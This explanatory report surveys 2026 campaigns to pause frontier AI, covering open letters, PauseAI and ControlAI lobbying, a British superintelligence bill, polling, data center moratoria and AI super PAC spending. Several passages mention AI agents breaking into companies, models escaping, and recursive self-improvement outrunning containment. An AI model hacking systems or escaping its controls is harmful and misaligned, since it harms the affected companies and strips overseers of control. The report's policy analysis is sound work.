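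Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States the same week. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump had decided that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The name of the dialogue therefore doesn't indicate that the two governments plan to discuss what MIRI wants to ban.

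The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

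Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on safety, but neither report describes any limit on how capable AI may become.

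These steps resemble the easier parts of MIRI's first two stages. A joint rule on military AI belongs to the first stage and an official channel to the second, although nothing suggests that the governments are following MIRI's plan. Declaring their chips and giving notice of training runs would do more to prepare for a halt, but the governments have not announced that they will do either.

The United States and China are moving further from the treaty's terms on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States would give up that lead, and members could normally buy AI chips from one another under supervision. Access to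 chips would give China a reason to join, but the American government would have to decide that a verified halt was safer than staying ahead.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A promise to notify each other before very large training runs would be a realistic next step. Neither side would have to slow down or admit inspectors, and each could compare the other's notices with what its intelligence agencies already know about large data centers.

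## Campaigns for a pause: letters, protests and lobbying

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt to frontier AI development, so people who want one have tried to build support for it. Some publish open letters or hold protests, while others brief legislators or help write bills. Since 2023, their main public request has grown from a six-month pause by companies to an open-ended ban by governments.

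### From a six-month pause to a global moratorium

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No company paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

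The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on May 30. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none had signed the pause letter. It was easier to sign because it committed nobody to any particular action. That November, 28 countries at a British summit acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement and the success of ChatGPT probably both helped officials to say this.

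In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Not all of them interpreted the text the same way. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. He said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Supporters could also disagree for years about whether the two conditions had been met, because both are vague.

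On September 29, 2026, a group of civil society organisations went further and demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters. They also asked investors to pause their financing. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the text, which sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

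- independent assessors certify models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down;
- companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their spending on safety;
- companies and their executives face civil and criminal liability for harm to people or the environment;
- governments prohibit abilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment;
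- governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

This demand is broader than the 2025 one because it would take existing products off the market. It defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, which might cover most of the leading models of 2026.

| Date | Demand | Support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Companies pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Over 30,000 people | No company paused |
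| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and several company heads | Governments acknowledged catastrophic risk at a summit |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Over 100,000 people | Legislators introduced bans in Britain and the United States in 2026 |
| September 2026 | Halt frontier AI until five conditions are met | More than 60 organisations and experts | No government had adopted it by early December |

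The order of events doesn't prove that the letters caused the bills, since the hacking incidents of summer 2026 came in between. There is better evidence that the signatories have changed. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors criticized the pause letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. The groups behind the 2026 call work on much the same present harms, but they also cite the existential threat and want everything stopped. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from March, include American teachers' and actors' unions, a congress of Christian leaders and groups that campaign against human extinction.

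The new allies do not necessarily trust the people who raised the alarm. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) rejects industry self-regulation but accepts the industry's warnings. The campaigns are also poorly coordinated. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four other letters from 2026, including "Pacing the Frontier", and found that relatively few people had signed more than one.

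### PauseAI and street protest

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers in several countries want a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until researchers can make them safe. They demonstrate outside company offices and at summits, and write to legislators.

Protests for a pause have been small. PauseAI's largest as of February 2026, held in London that month, drew about 300 people. A crowd that size puts little pressure on a government, although a protest can also attract journalists and new volunteers, who are harder to count.

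One of PauseAI's clearer successes came from a modest request. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google of breaking promises it had made in Seoul. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. The parliamentarians asked Google to keep its promises, which is much easier to support than a worldwide halt.

### ControlAI and the British Parliament

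ControlAI, a non-profit with offices in London, mostly works by asking politicians for meetings. Its staff explain the risk of extinction, then ask each politician to support a short public statement. The statement refers to the 2023 extinction warning, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for Britain to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

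ControlAI's British campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 5, 2026, about three employees had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 supporters, according to a comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they came to a meeting, 48.5% signed. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees then held several hearings on superintelligence. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, as its head reports in Andrea (2026), *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*.

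The comparison with eight other campaigns is less reliable. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. They calculate that ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill. They put ControlAI level with the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union and recruited 87 members of Parliament in a year.

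But 32 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest are unelected members of the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour gained MPs at about the same rate, and the People's Pledge gained them two and a half times as fast. ControlAI still did well for three people working on an unfamiliar subject, especially as AI companies and their allies had more than 530 recorded meetings with ministers over roughly the same period.

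The statement is also milder than ControlAI's goal, because it doesn't mention a ban and asks the government to do something it had already promised. Signing it shows that a politician will put their name next to the word "extinction", which few had done before. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) describes this as a deliberate sequence, in which the group first built a coalition that recognised the problem and then moved on to the case for a prohibition.

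Its supporters soon began to act in Parliament. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help (Hansard, 2026). In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The American states have declined to create a power to halt models.

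#### The British bill

On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Officials would struggle to test for this before the system acted, so the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor.

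- **Computing power.** Large providers would record who their customers are, how much computing they use and, where known, what for.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without real human direction.
- **Automated AI research.** Anyone who intentionally pursued it could go to prison for life, the same maximum as for building a superintelligence.

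A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reckless work that risks producing a superintelligence would also be a crime. Under the draft, work that has materially improved one of the dangerous skills is presumed to pose a substantial risk. Each new generation of frontier models has been better at hacking than the last, so ordinary model development could trigger the presumption. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably.

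Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States, ControlAI's draft defines automated research. Research counts as automated if an AI system sets or materially influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could avoid this definition by having an employee approve whatever its agents propose. The draft closes that loophole for the dangerous skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not repeat the wording for research, which Parliament could fix with one sentence.

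A British law would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and could move its research abroad. The draft's requirement that the government seek a worldwide ban may therefore matter more than its criminal penalties.

Bills from individual MPs seldom pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The government refused to back this one. In a letter on September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence that politicians will endorse a ban itself than the earlier statement was.

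The government has since moved a little. In September it was already considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons scheduled its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for November 19, with the Welsh nationalist MP Ben Lake due to ask for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

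It is hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes a letter he had just received from the government's AI Security Institute about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Legislators ControlAI had briefed were probably readier to ask about such a warning, but the institute would presumably have sent it anyway.

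### Encode and moderate bills

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have put algorithms in charge of some decisions about bail. The group later turned to frontier AI as well. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53, and has since given organisational support to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Its staff negotiate the wording of bills that a governor might sign, and they oppose drafts they consider too weak, such as Anthropic's.

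Encode has helped to pass laws that companies now have to obey, which neither PauseAI nor ControlAI has yet done. But SB 53, one of those laws, creates no power to stop a model. Encode's success rate is also partly due to its choice of easier targets, so it is weak evidence of how good the group would be at winning a ban.

The group faced hostility despite its moderation. While the group was campaigning for SB 53, OpenAI had a sheriff's deputy serve a subpoena on the group's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at his home. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. Calvin denied any connection to Musk and called the subpoena intimidation.

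### Whether to ask for what is necessary or what can pass

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI argues for speaking bluntly because listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an expert mentions extinction with embarrassment, an official concludes that the idea is disreputable, but if the expert treats it as a sensible worry that many scientists share, the official can do so too. Caution also reinforces itself, because when everyone who fears extinction talks to legislators about fraud or cyberattacks, each legislator who privately worries about extinction thinks they are alone and keeps quiet.

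Soares relies mainly on his own conversations and on the reception of a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence because people who find a message absurd are less likely to discuss it with the author. ControlAI's record is stronger evidence for his view because its staff approached strangers, talked openly about extinction and persuaded nearly half. But the politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the request.

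Other people in AI safety think that demanding a pause makes advocates less credible. Officials have time for only a few outside advisers and will favour those whose last proposal was usable, so they may not invite a group known for demanding the impossible to help draft legislation that can pass. Opponents can also portray a mild bill as the first step towards a ban if its supporters have already asked for one. They can use the 2023 letter against its supporters too, since companies have trained far more capable models than GPT-4 and humanity has survived. The signatories did not predict a disaster by any particular date, but people who remember only the alarm may take the next warning less seriously.

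Calling for a slowdown has probably become easier for legislators since 2023, when it meant contradicting the heads of the leading companies. By September 2026, several of those heads had asked for one themselves.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because how plainly campaigners describe the danger is a separate choice from how much they demand. ControlAI talked about extinction while asking only for regulation that ministers had already promised. A campaigner for incident reporting could likewise say that AI might kill everyone and that the state should at least learn when a model escapes. Soares's argument supports this approach and a demand for a treaty equally well, but it rules out hiding the reason for a bill to make it look more ordinary.

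A plain warning about extinction can seem insincere if the proposed remedy is far too small for the danger. A legislator who is told that humanity may die out, and that the answer is a published safety plan, may reasonably doubt that the speaker believes the warning.

#### Moving money from research to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that donors had this ratio backwards, because researchers had already produced more proposals than anyone was promoting in Congress. In his view, another paper would change little without advocates to bring it to legislators and give them a political reason not to ignore it.

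Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the argument is stronger now that advocates have the finished proposals they lacked in 2023. Nobody yet has a good legal definition of superintelligence or a proven way to check what another country's chips are doing, and developing these will take research that lobbyists cannot supply.

### Whether a radical wing helps moderates

Some advocates of a total ban count on a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for one in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group was and kept the description of the moderate group the same.

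Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

That last result is discouraging for advocates of an AI ban who count on this effect. PauseAI makes a radical demand but protests lawfully, so if the experiments are a guide, it does little to make Encode look moderate. Stop AI, a smaller American group whose members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office, more closely resembles the groups that helped moderates in the experiments.

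Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring motorway for several days. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes for such a small rise.

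Radical tactics usually hurt the group that uses them. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The activist's dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them, mainly because observers identified less with the protesters. Moderate groups benefit from these tactics only if the public can tell them apart from the radical ones. Most people have heard of several environmental organisations, but few could name two that campaign on AI, so the public might blame Encode for something Stop AI did. None of these studies was about AI, and none measured how legislators respond.

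### Whether talk of extinction moves people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three pre-registered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

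This is good evidence about what people feel after reading a few headlines. It doesn't settle whether the two subjects compete for space in newspapers or for time in a legislature, where an afternoon hearing on extinction leaves a committee less time for other subjects.

Worry may also fail to produce action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Philip Trippenbach and colleagues describe three barriers to the extinction message. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they expect next year's AI to be only slightly better than this year's. They also can't connect extinction to their own lives, as they can with a child's chatbot or their own job. In tests on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

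A larger British trial reached a similar result. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index ranks the messages but does not show what share of people would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so people were not indifferent to the subject.

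The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, also reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, based on a 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. If that is right, concern fell despite years of warnings. But polls are hard to compare, because a change in the question or in the people asked can move a result by many points. The survey also came before AI agents broke into companies in 2026, and those break-ins may have changed people's minds more than any campaign message could.

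These findings are consistent with ControlAI's success because its audience is politicians. After half an hour with an expert, a politician can help by signing a statement, while a voter who accepts the same argument has no obvious next step. The extinction message may therefore suit briefings better than rallies. Campaigners who talk about jobs or children instead to draw a crowd risk getting a law on those issues that does nothing to prevent extinction.

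### What the polls find

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports on a September survey of American adults. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, which is the president's main argument against slowing down.

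Public support for a halt depends on which AI development would stop. A September poll by CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). Opposition to superintelligence in particular is stronger. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had a reason to word the question favourably, but the later results are consistent with its finding.

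These answers are consistent with one another. Many people like the AI they use and see no need for a system that could overpower them. They would probably support a ban on superintelligence more readily than the moratorium of September 2026, which would remove products they already have. However, few polls mention drawbacks such as higher costs or slower medical progress, and support might shrink if they did.

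#### Why majorities may not decide votes

Suppose 70% of voters favour a strict AI law and 30% oppose it, but only 1% of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 4% of opponents. A candidate who backed the law would gain the votes of 0.7% of the electorate and lose those of 1.2%, despite the law's majority support. This calculation excludes campaign donations, which opponents who work in the industry or invest in it may also make.

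Gun control in the United States shows how a committed minority can block a policy that most people support. In 2013, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Opponents were outnumbered, but many of them chose candidates on that issue alone.

Voters also do not know which party to reward on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better. A voter who wants a pause cannot get one by voting for a party unless its candidates say they will support one. Campaigners therefore have a reason to press candidates for specific promises, such as a vote for a particular bill, before trying to raise a majority from 64% to 74%.

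## Data center opposition and the 2026 US elections

The most popular restriction on AI in the United States is a limit on data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. Most supporters are motivated by concerns other than human extinction, such as their electricity bills. But building a frontier model requires a great deal of computing, so some people who fear extinction from AI hope that opposition to data centers will slow AI down or bring them allies.

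### The local votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction and sided against data centers in 40, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that almost 20 of the votes were in Ohio and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

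The measures differed in strictness. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, only set conditions for large companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

Opponents of data centers complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and a utility that builds new lines and power stations for it may spread the cost over all its customers. Many sites also use water for cooling, and some burn gas to make their own power. In Texas, Democrats campaigned against a tax exemption for data centers that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Gina Hinojosa, who won the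 governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

The 41 places are not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. But opposition is also common nationally. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Many of them may still be content to use AI that runs in data centers elsewhere.

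### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, who later proposed the ban on superintelligence, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) in March 2026. More than 100 communities had local moratoriums by then, according to his Senate office.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the country, even those already under construction. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers other sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, as AI chips often require. Existing data centers could keep running, but replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. If so, the country's AI computing capacity would shrink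 as chips wore out.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- federal officials approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth;
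- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affect.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. But the bill would reverse who benefits from delay. While 41 senators can now block a strict AI law, under the moratorium the industry would need a new law to lift the construction ban, and 41 senators could block it.

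Opponents of the moratorium can fairly object that some conditions for ending it are almost impossible to meet. No policy can prevent every job loss from AI, so what its sponsors call a "reasonable pause" might never end. A shortage of computing would also raise prices for hospitals, researchers and businesses that use existing models safely.

#### The ban on chip exports

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover all three sets of conditions, including those on subsidies and union labour. Probably no country would qualify at first, so the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China.

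*Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, describes this clause as a way to "promote global AI safety coordination" and protect humanity from existential risks. The clause offers other governments roughly the same bargain as MIRI's draft treaty, in which countries that accept limits on AI can buy chips. But unlike the treaty, which requires only limits on AI, S. 4214 also requires foreign governments to adopt much of the American left's economic programme. A government that would accept the safety rules might refuse the rest and buy Chinese chips instead.

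#### How the bill connects bills and extinction

Sanders and his House co-sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, deliberately combine local complaints with concerns about existential risk. The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will "wipe us out". The next finding is about a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings also cite the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

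The bill's operative text does less about extinction than its findings suggest. It asks for federal approval before a product's release, so a law could satisfy it without covering models that a company uses only internally. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center with 11 kinds of information, such as noise, water use and wages. The list omits the number of chips and the models trained on them, which officials would want to know to prevent a loss of control. The bill also sets no fine or prison term for building during the moratorium.

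### How much data center limits could reduce the risk

Goldman Sachs warned after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). The affected share of all computing would be smaller, because existing data centers would keep running.

Suppose companies had planned to double their computing capacity steadily over two years, from 100 units to 200, and permanently lost 45% of the expansion. They would end with 155 units, which they had planned to reach 11 months earlier. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as MIRI's treaty proposal assumes, about three months of progress would make up for the missing chips. Fewer chips would probably slow algorithm research too, so the real delay might be somewhat longer.

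A delay of several months across the whole American industry would be more than any company has accepted voluntarily. But a company short of computing power can keep its largest training runs on schedule by limiting its customers' use or raising prices. Existing data centers are also big enough for dangerous work. Under the treaty drafters' assumptions, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips performs 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, in about 12 days.

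METR tentatively found that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. This is another reason for doubt, because limits on new data centers would restrict research done by AI only by making chips scarcer.

#### Moving elsewhere

A developer that one town rejects can try another, and even a statewide ban leaves 49 other states, some of them eager for the tax revenue and construction jobs. Companies can also look for sites that attract less opposition. Nvidia's response to the backlash includes converting old telephone buildings, according to a headline carried with The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*. Elon Musk said after the election that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing".

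These moves cost money and time, so local bans do slow construction a little. The more serious problem is that a national moratorium would send projects abroad, where American officials could not inspect them or order a shutdown. The chip clause in S. 4214 is meant to prevent this and makes the bill much stronger than a construction ban alone. But the clause would not affect chips that foreign companies already own, and it would give China more reason to expand its own chip production.

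#### Slower building and safer models

Delaying a model's training by six months makes it safer only if someone uses the time to make it safer. Safety researchers also need chips, and a company with too few might cut their share first because their experiments rarely bring in revenue. Legislators and treaty negotiators would benefit more reliably from a delay, because their work doesn't need a data center.

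A limit on construction would also treat a data center used only to answer customers' questions the same as one where AI agents design their successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research delays only the second use. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction while giving up as little as possible would therefore restrict training runs or automated research before restricting buildings. The main attraction of building limits is that voters already support them.

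### Whether to join a coalition with other motives

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a 2023 forum post, argues against seeking AI rules on grounds other than extinction risk. In its example, politicians restrict AI because users can trick models into giving dangerous answers. Companies then fix that problem, and the politicians expect the restrictions to end. Campaigners who then bring up extinction have to explain why they never mentioned it before and amend a law whose supporters think it has done its job. The post also argues that describing AI as dangerous may encourage governments to build it for their armies. Its author has since changed some of these views.

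If a company built its own clean power plant, recycled its cooling water and paid the town generously, most local objections to its data center would disappear, but its AI models would be just as dangerous. Residents who had won these concessions might then defend the data center because it paid for their school.

One reader replied to the post that even flawed rules help establish AI as an industry that needs oversight. The reader assumed an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough to give warnings, and gave imperfect rules a 50% chance of working in that case and none otherwise. That gives imperfect rules a 40% chance overall, compared with 5% for a strategy whose chance of working is the same however fast AI develops. The numbers are made up and aren't evidence that data center limits have anything like a 50% chance of working, but they illustrate why someone might accept a rule that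 would fail in the worst case.

Supporters of broad coalitions can also point out that large reforms have rarely passed on a single motive. In 1806 British abolitionists backed a law against supplying slaves to foreign and enemy territories, which Parliament could support as a way to weaken France in wartime. The law ended a large part of the British slave trade, and Parliament abolished the rest the next year.

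The nuclear test ban of 1963 turned out differently. Much of its public support came from fear of radioactive fallout in milk and children's bones. The treaty moved most testing underground, the fallout declined, and the protest movement shrank while the superpowers went on testing and building weapons. The treaty still helped by giving the two governments practice at reaching agreements, and they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

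The British law restricted the trade that abolitionists wanted to end, whatever its other supporters' motives. The test ban addressed the complaint behind it but left the weapons in place. Data center limits fall somewhere between the two. They restrict something dangerous AI needs, but companies can often address the complaints without building less. A coalition would be more useful to people who fear extinction if it demanded something that cleaner power couldn't satisfy. For example, a town or state could approve a data center only if the developer reports its largest training runs. That demand might put off voters who only want lower bills, and federal preemption could void it.

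Campaigners can join the coalition without hiding their own reasons. Sanders mentions both electricity prices and the end of humanity in the same bill, so no ally can later claim to be surprised. The partners may still disagree about what they would accept for lifting a moratorium. If Congress offered cheap electricity and union jobs but no safety approval, many of them would have little reason to refuse.

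### The money in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day as the local votes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still undecided.

The 2026 general election was also the first in which AI groups spent heavily, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states' laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its fundraising then stalled, as *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes. Brockman withdrew a $25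 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and the network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

The main network on the other side, Public First, supports binding rules for frontier companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

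By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Industry groups spent $27.9 million, and groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Either total may be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

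The reported figures for these races therefore don't fit the common picture of a rich industry outspending a few worried citizens. Much of the money for safety also came from the AI company Anthropic and its employees. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules Congress writes, and critics of its draft bill would not want it to choose the legislators as well.

### The races they contested

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

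In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage lists three competitive general election races in which Leading the Future backed Republicans, all of whom lost. Hashim counts South Carolina as the group's only competitive race. Public First supported candidates from both parties, with very different results for each party. The table covers the 13 candidates Gage names as backed by the two networks, but not Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

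| Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats backed by Leading the Future | 1 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future | 0 | 3 |
| Democrats backed by Public First | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Public First | 1 | 4 |

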